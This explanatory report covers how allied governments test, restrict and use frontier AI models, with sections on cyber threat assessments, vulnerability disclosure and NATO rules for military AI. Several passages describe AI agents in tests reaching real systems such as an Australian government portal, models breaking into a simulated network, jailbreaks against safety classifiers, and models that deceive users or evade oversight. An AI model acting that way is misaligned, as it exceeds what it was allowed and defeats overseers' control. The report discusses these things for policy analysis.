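# National security and AI safety policy among allied governments: threat assessments, testing and access to models

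## The agencies, meetings and models involved

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a handful of American companies build most of them. Security and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied countries now test these models, use them, and advise on who else may have them. In June 2026 that work raised the question of whether an allied government may use an American model that Washington considers a security risk. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had just barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from two new models by the American company Anthropic. Allied governments could not use the models for the nearly three weeks that the order stood.

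A government's reasons for wanting to keep a piece of commercial software from its allies start with what the software can do.

### The models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available because, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws. This is staged release, in which a developer gives a model first to selected defenders and only later, if at all, to the public.

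Two successors followed on 9 June. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 at first only to Glasswing's members. According to its launch announcement, the two share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about cyberattacks, most questions on biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fires, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 has its cyber safeguards turned off.

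Fable 5 has the same hacking skill that makes Mythos 5 worth restricting, but uses classifiers to block access to it. A user could reach it through a safeguard bypass, often called a jailbreak, which is a method of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every bypass, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

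OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was among the leading models of the summer of 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) called it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its own risk framework.

### Why finding flaws is dual-use

A dual-use capability can be used for both protection and harm. The ability to find software flaws is one of the clearest examples, as one of Mythos Preview's discoveries shows.

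OpenBSD is an operating system known for tight security and used to run firewalls. For 27 years its code contained a flaw that allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it remotely, just by connecting to it. The AI model Mythos Preview found the flaw, and Anthropic told the maintainers, who patched it. If a criminal gang had found it first with the same model, it could have run the same search, kept the flaw secret and crashed somebody's firewall on a day of its choosing. Nothing in the request "find the flaws in this code" would distinguish the gang from Anthropic. A patch also doesn't end the danger at once, because it protects only the machines whose owners install it and shows attentive attackers where the flaw was.

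Biology has the same dual-use problem. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing the viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. This ability is useful for gene therapy, but Anthropic says that in the wrong hands it could also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

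A developer cannot remove the harmful uses of such a skill and sell only the harmless ones. Classifiers separate the two roughly, and Anthropic admits that Fable 5's classifiers also block harmless requests. The agencies therefore have a role in deciding who gets the model and with how many safeguards.

### Who does what

Newspaper reports often lump together bodies with quite different jobs. Intelligence agencies collect secrets, civilian cyber agencies help others defend their networks, and evaluation institutes measure what AI models can do.

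| Body | Kind | Part of | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US intelligence agency | Department of Defense | Secretary of defense; the director of national intelligence coordinates its intelligence work |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US civilian cyber agency | Department of Homeland Security | Secretary of homeland security |
| Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | UK intelligence agency | Stands on its own | Foreign secretary |
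| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | UK cyber agency for the public and business | GCHQ | Foreign secretary, through GCHQ's director |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US evaluation institute | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | Secretary of commerce |
| AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | UK evaluation institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Science and technology secretary |

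The NSA and GCHQ intercept foreign communications and get into foreign computer systems. They also protect their own governments' secrets. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in 2026, gave the NSA's director the added task of judging whether a new model's cyber capabilities exceed a classified threshold. CISA, which does no spying, protects the networks of civilian federal departments and advises companies that run infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines. The NSA and CISA often publish together. On 8 September 2026, for example, they and the FBI jointly warned that China-based companies were distilling American frontier models (training their own models on the American models' answers) on an industrial scale.

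Britain's NCSC deals with the public but is part of GCHQ, a signals intelligence agency. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* calls the NCSC the UK's "national technical authority for cyber security, including AI". Australia, Canada and New Zealand have the same arrangement, and their cyber chiefs each signed NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) as the head of a centre inside a signals intelligence agency. The United States, the fifth member of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, was the only country with two signatures, one from the NSA and one from CISA.

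This organisational detail matters because of dual use. An agency that both spies and defends can report a flaw so that the vendor fixes it, or keep the flaw and use it against somebody. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, relayed a Politico report that American agencies including the NSA and CISA had been testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage. Such an agency is also a customer when it advises on who else should have the model.

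CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattack and in biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre took that name in autumn 2026. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing by an outside body before the developer releases a model is called pre-deployment evaluation.

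Besides testing models, CAISI represents American interests abroad against what NIST calls burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technology. An ally that relies on CAISI's findings about a model therefore depends on a body that also has the job of arguing against that ally's rules for the model's maker.

Who runs CAISI in practice is less clear than the table suggests. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned three months after taking over in April 2026. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a story in The Information, citing an unnamed White House official, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior people to the White House. They would report there to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national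 cyber director. If that happens, the commerce secretary will have rather less control over the centre than the chart shows.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It says its tasks include testing leading systems before release and briefing policymakers in Britain and allied governments. It needs developers' cooperation. In the autumn of 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had released a newer Mythos model without giving the institute its usual chance to test it first.

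### Safety and security

Both evaluation institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025. The word they lost and the word the British one gained mean different things.

AI safety means preventing harm from an AI system, including accidents and loss of control. For example, a model might deceive its user or evade its human supervisors without anyone asking it to. AI security means protecting against hostile actors who attack an AI system or use it to attack others, such as a gang that tricks Fable 5 into writing a hacking tool. Restricting a model to vetted users helps against the gang, but it does nothing to stop the model from misbehaving when a vetted user is using it.

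Officials do not keep to this distinction. In February 2025 a British minister explained UK AISI's new name to Parliament with the examples of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are harms committed by people (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Yet UK AISI's list of research areas includes safety subjects alongside cyber misuse: alignment (whether a system behaves as its makers intend), control, and whether models can copy themselves and evade oversight. In the United States, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued for government testing in May 2025 by asking "Is this a safe model?", within days of removing "safety" from the name of the US institute (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

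Companies also blur the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Anthropic's launch announcement discusses the two under separate headings, which seems right, but its measure of misaligned behaviour counts both deception by the model and the model's cooperation with a user who means harm. An institute's name is therefore a poor guide to its work, and it is more useful to ask what harm its staff are testing for and whether anyone has to intend that harm for it to occur.

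### Where allies meet

No meeting of allies can overrule an American export order. That limit applied to the many meetings held in June and July 2026, including some that newspapers had high hopes for.

The best-known international meetings on AI are a series of summits held at Bletchley Park in England (2023) and in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). They include many countries not allied with the United States, and negotiations over access to American models have mostly taken place elsewhere.

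The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies: the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, with the European Union taking part. It has no formal powers, as B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) notes, and serves mainly to coordinate policy and exchange views. Its promises therefore depend on each government's willingness to carry them out at home. The leaders talk in private, publish a joint statement and can invite whom they like. They met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the guests at one closed lunch included the heads of AI companies. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reported that nothing binding came of the lunch.

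NATO is a military alliance of 32 countries, bound by treaty to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. At its summits, leaders decide by consensus, but what they agree is usually a political commitment that no court can enforce. The pledge made at The Hague in 2025 is typical. Outlook India's *Turkey Hosts NATO Summit After 22 Years* (2026) describes it as 5% of each ally's GDP for defence by 2035, and the follow-up summit in Ankara in July 2026 as devoted to plans for meeting that target. Summit declarations are public, while much of the military planning behind them is secret. Stanciuc expected almost no official statement on access to American AI from the Ankara summit, and expected the argument to continue informally.

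Five Eyes has no leaders' summit like those of the G7 and NATO. Its agency chiefs and their staff meet in private, where they can share intelligence that would rarely be shared at a G7 or NATO meeting. The tradeoff is that fewer countries take part. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada belong to all three groups, but France, Germany and Italy are outside Five Eyes, and Japan is outside both Five Eyes and NATO. Australia and New Zealand belong only to Five Eyes.

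The public sees only what the Five Eyes agencies choose to publish, mostly joint guidance for companies and other organisations. Their statement on frontier AI of 22 June 2026 was of this type and is not binding. CyberScoop noted that the six agencies did not specifically cite secret or classified sources for their conclusion, so outsiders did not have the evidence for it.

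## How security agencies describe the risk from AI

The public warnings of allied cyber agencies rest on a threat model with four parts: a capability that could do harm, an actor who wants to use it, a way for that actor to access it, and a target with a weakness. No agency sets the model out in quite these words. An attack needs all four parts, so a government can reduce the risk by acting on any one of them, and each calls for a different policy.

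### Capability, actor, access and target

Before governments had many test results to go on, they had to estimate what AI models could do. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. The agency expected novices to gain most in phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or opening malicious files. It thought the most capable states might use AI to write malware, if they had enough good examples to train a model on. It expected AI to help all three groups steal data, but to give none of them more than minimal help in moving from machine to machine inside a network. The agency assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI in the next two years, and told readers to keep that assumption under review.

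According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a lecture in June 2026 that his agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May. The agency believed that about 75% of them had links to states. By November, Horne was naming China as the state that worried him most. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* quoted his judgement that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure and was best placed to do it. Beijing has repeatedly denied similar accusations.

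Limits on access are meant to keep AI capabilities from people who would misuse them. They work best on a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can refuse a customer. They do nothing about an open-weight model, whose parameters are published so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had found attackers combining ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who resell access to a company's model without its permission.

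Defenders control the target of an attack, and patching a flaw protects the system from attacks on that flaw, whoever the attacker is and whatever model they use. In June 2026, CISA cut the deadline for US officials to deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days, citing AI as the reason (Satter, 2026, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*).

Governments can also link these policies. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, a model's result on a capability test determines whether the order's rules on early access apply to it.

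### The warning of 22 June 2026

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, is a three-page call to action addressed mainly to company boards and executives. The agencies expect frontier models to exceed what industry anticipates and to transform both cyber attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

The Five Eyes agencies do not specify what they expect to happen within months, and journalists interpreted the warning differently. CyberScoop took the agencies to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available to the public within the year, despite the companies' efforts to hold them back. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, citing the Guardian, described models that could take down governments and businesses. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks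 may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) connected the warning with fears that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would catch up with American developers.

If the public will have these abilities within a year anyway, restricting a model gives defenders a few months to patch and little else. If the worry is that hostile states will catch up, it becomes more important to stop them from stealing or copying American models. Near the end, the agencies make the more modest claim that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. This is hard to dispute, and it is enough to justify their advice.

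The advice consists of five actions:

1. Cut unnecessary access to systems, and isolate those that do not need a connection to the outside.
2. Patch faster, since AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems, require strong authentication and review permissions regularly.
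5. Rehearse for incidents, on the assumption that some breaches will succeed.

The agencies admit that none of this advice is new, and Satter called the statement "light on details". But old advice fits their argument, because if AI mostly helps attackers exploit familiar weaknesses faster, organisations need to fix them sooner. All five actions concern the target, the only part of the threat model that a company board can do much about.

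The agencies also urge organisations to use AI in their own defence, for instance to find flaws earlier and respond to incidents faster. That depends on access to a good model. The statement came out while the American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was in force, but did not mention it. Four of the six officials who signed the statement headed agencies in countries whose citizens could not use either model because of the order.

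The six agencies also gave no probabilities, named no hostile state or AI model, and cited no test results. They did not mention open-weight models, models that act against their makers' wishes, or their own use of AI for spying. They probably left some of this out because agencies in five countries had to agree on the wording. One of the six, NCSC New Zealand, was more specific on its own website, where *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* points to guidance on the risk from "frontier AI products like Claude Mythos Preview".

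The statement also gives little detail on who will pay for the patching. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney's United States Studies Centre said in Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* that large companies already spend money on security, but small and medium-sized firms that have not would be "like sitting ducks". Advice to patch faster is of little use to a firm with one part-time IT contractor unless somebody helps it to do so.

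### What had changed since May 2025

Thirteen months earlier the British agency, the NCSC, had published a much more careful document, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. The assessment draws on classified intelligence as well as public material and uses a fixed scale of probability words, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35% and "highly likely" means 80 to 90%.

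| | NCSC, May 2025 | Five Eyes agencies, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 2027 | "Months" |
| Certainty | Probability words with fixed ranges | Flat predictions, such as "breaches will occur" |
| Who gains | Highly capable states most; novices gain from a low base | "Malicious actors" |
| Fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely up to 2027 | No forecast |
| AI for defenders | Only a remote chance that everyone has it by 2027 | Everyone should use it |

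The difference is partly due to the documents' purposes. An intelligence assessment informs officials who have to weigh risks against each other, while a call to action is meant to prompt executives to act. A missing probability therefore does not necessarily reflect a change of mind.

Of the agencies' forecasts, the one about automation is the most likely to have changed. In May 2025 the NCSC expected that advanced attacks would still need skilled people, who would use AI for parts of the work. In December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated, well-defended company network with no human help. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that this did not prove AI could reliably do the same to any real organisation, or that it could evade a capable security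 team. The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards.

At least part of the capability that the NCSC had thought unlikely to appear by 2027 existed in a laboratory in 2026. The analysts had not ruled this out, since "unlikely" on their scale leaves about a one in three chance, and they had warned that technical surprise was likely. But anyone who took the forecast as a reason to wait until 2027 would have lost a year of preparation.

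Real attacks changed less than the models did. When the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, it added that none of the weaknesses involved was new, as Martin noted. This was roughly what it had predicted in its 2025 assessment, which expected more intrusions by improved versions of known methods. Horne made the same point in his November speech and blamed organisations that had been "doing tech on the cheap" for decades.

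Probability words can also change when others report an agency's forecast. In November 2026 the NCSC published a forecast to 2028 about the use of AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure. In such attacks, criminals lock up data and demand payment. The Straits Times reported the agency's judgement as "highly likely", but *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, gives it as "likely". On the agency's scale, "likely" can mean a probability as low as 55%.

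### How safety became security

Allied governments once described the risk from AI as coming from accidents as much as from hostile actors. In November 2023 the countries at Bletchley Park signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

The British government's priorities had shifted by the Paris summit of February 2025. About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. A British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address harder questions about national security. Downing Street said it did not know why the United States had not signed.

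Britain's complaint about the Paris text was accurate, since the text dealt mostly with subjects such as access, sustainability and work. It is less clear what Britain gained by refusing to sign. The fact-checking charity Full Fact said the refusal risked undercutting Britain's credibility as a leader in trustworthy AI, which the Bletchley summit had done much to establish.

Three days after the Paris summit closed, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but this is hard to reconcile with the announcement, because the institute had earlier listed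 "societal impacts" among the things it tested for.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected that the narrower scope could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed, and that it was unclear who else in government would deal with them. This seems to be the strongest complaint about the change. When a biased system denies someone a loan, that person is harmed, but no attacker is involved, so a threat model built around attackers does not cover the case.

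When Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he complained that people had for too long used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. Yet the work he assigned the new centre was almost entirely about national security. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for back doors and hostile influence in foreign AI systems. Wired had reported in March that NIST had told the institute's outside partners to drop "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from their stated aims. One researcher told the magazine that algorithms that discriminate against ordinary users might now go unchecked.

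The two governments had decent reasons for ending up with similar lists. Security agencies already know a lot about hacking and weapons, and a tester can check whether a model gives working help with either. There is far less agreement on how to measure fairness. The word "demonstrable" is a problem, though, because nobody can demonstrate a loss of control over an AI system as they can a hacking tool, at least until it has begun to happen, so a centre that waits for a demonstration will start late.

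### Warning about a tool and wanting it

Politico's report of the NSA testing Mythos for espionage suggests that the agencies that warn about AI's hacking skill also have uses for it. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reported that US intelligence agencies had early access to Anthropic's two newer models and that Anthropic employees were working with the NSA. These second-hand press accounts support the claim that the NSA had the models, but they don't establish what it found with them.

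Some government uses of AI raise no conflict. In Project DROMOS, the NCSC used frontier AI to check the British government's own code, which the government has good reason to fix. techUK reported that the pilot found hundreds of potential flaws.

The difficult case is a flaw in software that everybody uses. Suppose an NSA analyst using Mythos finds a flaw like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. If the agency tells the maintainers, they can write a patch that makes everyone who installs it safer, including both American power companies and foreign ministries. If the agency keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to get into foreign systems until somebody else finds it, but American and allied systems remain open to anyone who does.

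The US government published its rules for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret for intelligence use in 2017, as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials from several departments weigh how widely people use the affected product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage the flaw could do and how valuable it is for intelligence. Britain's GCHQ described its own process in 2018 and said it starts from the position that disclosure is best. Both countries keep the deliberations secret.

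The best-known failure came just before those rules appeared. The NSA had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Microsoft had issued a patch the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used the tool to spread around the world. It disrupted hospitals across England, harming patients in the United Kingdom, America's closest intelligence partner.

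Models like Mythos weaken the case for keeping a software flaw secret, because that case depends on nobody else finding it. In a 2017 RAND study of about 200 previously unknown flaws, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose only 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. At the time, finding such flaws took scarce human experts. If hundreds of companies and a few hostile states can run a capable model over the same code, the rate should be much higher, and an agency that keeps a flaw secret should expect others to find it soon.

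This argument for disclosure is weaker if few others have the model. An agency that can use Mythos while most of the world cannot has less reason to fear that somebody else will find the same flaw, so restricting access makes the flaws it keeps secret more valuable. The NSA therefore has its own interest in who gets access, in addition to its sincere concern about misuse. This is an inference from incentives, and no public evidence shows that this interest shaped any American decision. Allies would still be wise to consider it when they receive American advice about a model's dangers.

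### When the harm has no hostile actor

In 2026, American companies were testing AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents reached real computer systems. One of those systems was an Australian government portal. The trouble came from a company in an allied country, and no hostile state or criminal gang was directing the agents.

The threat model fits this case badly. The capability and the target were both present, but the actor was software whose makers did not want it to do what it did, and it already had access because it was running on its developer's own account. Intelligence on Chinese or Russian hackers would have given no warning. Limiting the model to trusted customers would not have helped either, because the developer would be the most trusted of them.

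The NCSC's public warnings that autumn were still about people who use AI to attack. According to Martin, the agency's November 2026 post was about "threat actors" whom it blamed for taking up software designed for authorised security testing. The summary of its annual review on the subject, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), describes AI as "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors", though likely to make them faster and more efficient. That judgement is sensible for hostile actors, but it does not apply to an agent that gets into a government portal during a test.

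The practical advice held up better than the description of the risk. After UK AISI's results in December, Haigh told organisations to take services off the internet where they could, fix flaws within hours and make sure they could isolate a compromised system. These measures work against a stray AI agent as well as a criminal because they do not depend on the intruder's motives.

It also leaves protection entirely to the people whose systems an agent might reach. The developer is better placed to prevent the problem, by cutting tests off from the internet, limiting what an agent may do and monitoring it while it works. Security agencies have long dealt with a similar problem, insider threats, in which a trusted employee with valid passwords does damage from within. They give each employee only the access the job requires and check how it is used. The fourth action in the Five Eyes statement,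 on limiting and reviewing permissions, could apply to AI agents with little rewriting.

The British government does study control, through UK AISI, and the institute's findings were becoming more relevant to the cyber agencies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that the two models in the December test had "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", which the institute had not seen before. The testers had told the models to break in, so the result is not evidence of a loss of control. It does suggest that an agent that strayed from a future test could get further than the ones that strayed in 2026.

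The agencies lack an established response to incidents involving an ally's company. When they trace an attack to a hostile state, governments can name the state publicly, expel its diplomats or impose sanctions. These measures are of little use to the Australian government against an American developer whose models it may want to buy. Australia needs the developer to tell it promptly what happened, and needs the US government, which has its own interests in the developer, to insist on that disclosure.

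## What allies have agreed about military and intelligence use of AI

Allied governments have promised each other a lot about how their armed forces will use AI, but little about how their intelligence agencies will. Few of these promises are legally binding, and governments mostly check their own compliance. The fiercest dispute of 2026 over limits on military AI was between the US government and one of its suppliers, Anthropic.

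### NATO's six principles

NATO's defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, as NATO (2021) announced. At its core are six principles of responsible use, whose wording Security Affairs reproduced:

- **Lawfulness:** AI applications will comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, "as applicable".
- **Responsibility and accountability:** people will use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a human will be clearly responsible.
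- **Explainability and traceability:** applications will be "appropriately understandable", and NATO or national bodies will have ways to review them.
- **Reliability:** each application will have a well-defined use, and its owners will test it for that use throughout its life.
- **Governability:** people will be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.
- **Bias mitigation:** developers and users will try to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

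If an army uses AI to pick out tanks in drone footage, these principles require someone to test the system on that kind of footage, an officer to answer for its mistakes, and the crew to have a way to switch it off. They do not set a maximum error rate or require a person to approve each strike. Words like "appropriate" leave those decisions to each government.

The reliability principle is easier to apply to a tank detector than to a frontier model. Soldiers might use the same chatbot to translate a letter, write code and summarise intelligence reports, and nobody can define all its uses in advance, let alone test each one.

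NATO made a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board responsible for putting the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one person to the board. Under the board's terms, the leaders of AI projects within NATO's own organisation periodically assess themselves against the principles, and will also have to comply with a certification standard once the board issues one. National governments "may choose" to use the board's tools. The terms also bar the board from raising "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

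The board therefore has no power to inspect the French army or stop an American project. Allied forces belong to their own countries, not to NATO, so the principles are voluntary in most places where soldiers would apply them.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, with generative AI as a priority. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that only a summary was public at the time, with few details. In the summary, NATO keeps the strategy's six principles unchanged but acknowledges that frontier models differ from AI built for a single task. It also promises the beginnings of an alliance-wide system for testing AI through a network of affiliated test centres, which would give smaller members somewhere to check suppliers' claims.

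The revision is firmer about adopting AI than about restraining it. Members are to take "measurable steps" to build AI into their forces, through commitments in NATO's defence planning process. The summary offers standards, assessment templates and good practices for responsible use. A country that adopts AI slowly can expect questions from its allies in the planning process, but no comparable procedure exists for a country that neglects a principle of responsible use.

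Pressure to adopt new technology has since grown. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), leaders endorsed a plan in 2025 to bring new technology into allied forces within 24 months, partly by getting governments to "accept risk". That is fast for military procurement but slow for frontier AI. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with a successor in about two months, so an army that takes the full 24 months will field a model several generations old.

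### What leaders said about AI in Ankara

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, soon after the American export order on Anthropic's two models. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) contains one sentence on AI: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models."

In their declaration, the leaders did not mention responsible use or say whose models they would adopt. If the models are American, the allies have announced that they are adopting products the US government can withhold from them. The omissions are partly because the declaration is short. *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026), a commentary from Dublin City University, contrasted its six clauses with the nearly forty points that leaders agreed in Washington in 2024.

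Press reports just before the summit described an argument over access to AI models. Stanciuc, citing Politico, wrote that President Trump was arriving with unusual leverage because his government decides which allies get the most advanced models. European governments wanted access to Mythos, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could even evaluate it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico that AI was "fundamentally changing the threat landscape" and that NATO had to adapt. These reports show what officials wanted to discuss, but not what anyone said in Ankara.

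Governments have several reasons to keep such a subject off the formal agenda. A summit declaration needs the agreement of 32 governments, and Russia will read it closely. Stanciuc reported that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. A detailed discussion of what the model can do might also reveal where allied systems are weak. NATO also has no models to share. Washington decides who gets access, and it can give Britain more than it gives Hungary as long as nobody has to justify the difference to both governments together.

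NATO already handles offensive cyber tools in a similar way. Since 2018 members have been able to offer a cyber operation for a NATO mission while keeping control of it, so an ally can promise to disable an enemy radar without showing the other members how. This arrangement protects the tool, but it favours countries with close ties to Washington and leaves parliaments without a written commitment they can use to hold anyone to account.

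### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States proposed its own rules for a wider group of countries on 16 February 2023, when the State Department unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* described the declaration as a set of guidelines with no legal force.

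By November, 47 states had endorsed a revised text, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023). The U.S. State Department's (2023) list included Germany, Japan, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, along with Libya and Malawi. It did not include New Zealand or the NATO members Norway and Poland. The total had reached 54 by the following March, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China, Russia and India did not endorse the text.

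Under the declaration's ten measures, states should review the legality of their military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the applications with the gravest consequences, test systems throughout their lives and be able to switch them off. Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces the overarching requirement that military use take place "within a responsible human chain of command and control".

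The transparency measure calls for methods and data that a country's own defence personnel can audit and, as in NATO, gives outside inspectors no role. The revision also removed the February draft's most specific promise, which was to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that promise in 2022, so the omission did not release them from it, but the other endorsing states never had to take a position on it.

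The Hague meeting was the first of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. China attended these summits, although it is not a member of NATO and has not endorsed the Political Declaration.

| Text | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021 | All NATO members | Open only to members |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 states by March 2024, including the US, UK, Germany and Japan | China, Russia, India |
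| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the US and China | Israel attended but did not sign; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the US and UK | China attended but did not endorse it |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 states present, including the UK, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea | The US and China |

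The REAIM texts became more specific as they lost support. In The Hague, governments mostly invited each other to write national policies on military AI. The Seoul blueprint restored a reference to human control over nuclear weapons. At A Coruña in February 2026, the signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. They also agreed to share information on how they oversee military AI, where national security allowed.

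None of this goes far beyond the Political Declaration, which the United States wrote. The American refusal to sign at A Coruña is therefore hard to explain by the text's content, and probably owes more to the Trump administration's dislike of international rules on AI. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like restraint but fears being the only one to practise it. The United States, which has the most capable models, and China, its main rival, have now both declined to sign, which makes it harder for other governments to feel safe signing.

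The texts also deal with armed forces, and it is not always clear whether they cover intelligence agencies. The NSA is part of the US defence department, so the Political Declaration arguably applies to it, but Britain's GCHQ is not part of the Ministry of Defence. The declaration might therefore apply to only one of the two agencies, even if analysts at both used the same model on the same intercepted messages.

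### Five Eyes ministers in Sydney

The Five Eyes countries have published no equivalent set of principles for AI in intelligence work, but their security ministers discussed AI in Sydney on 26 August 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime* (2026) listed the participants as the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, and ministers from Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

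The host, Australia's home affairs minister Tony Burke, told reporters that the "massive acceleration in the capacity to cause harm" through AI had dominated the talks. The ministers also discussed using AI against terrorism, drug smuggling, scam centres and organised crime. They watched a display of aerial and maritime drones, which Australia is adding to its surveillance of vessels.

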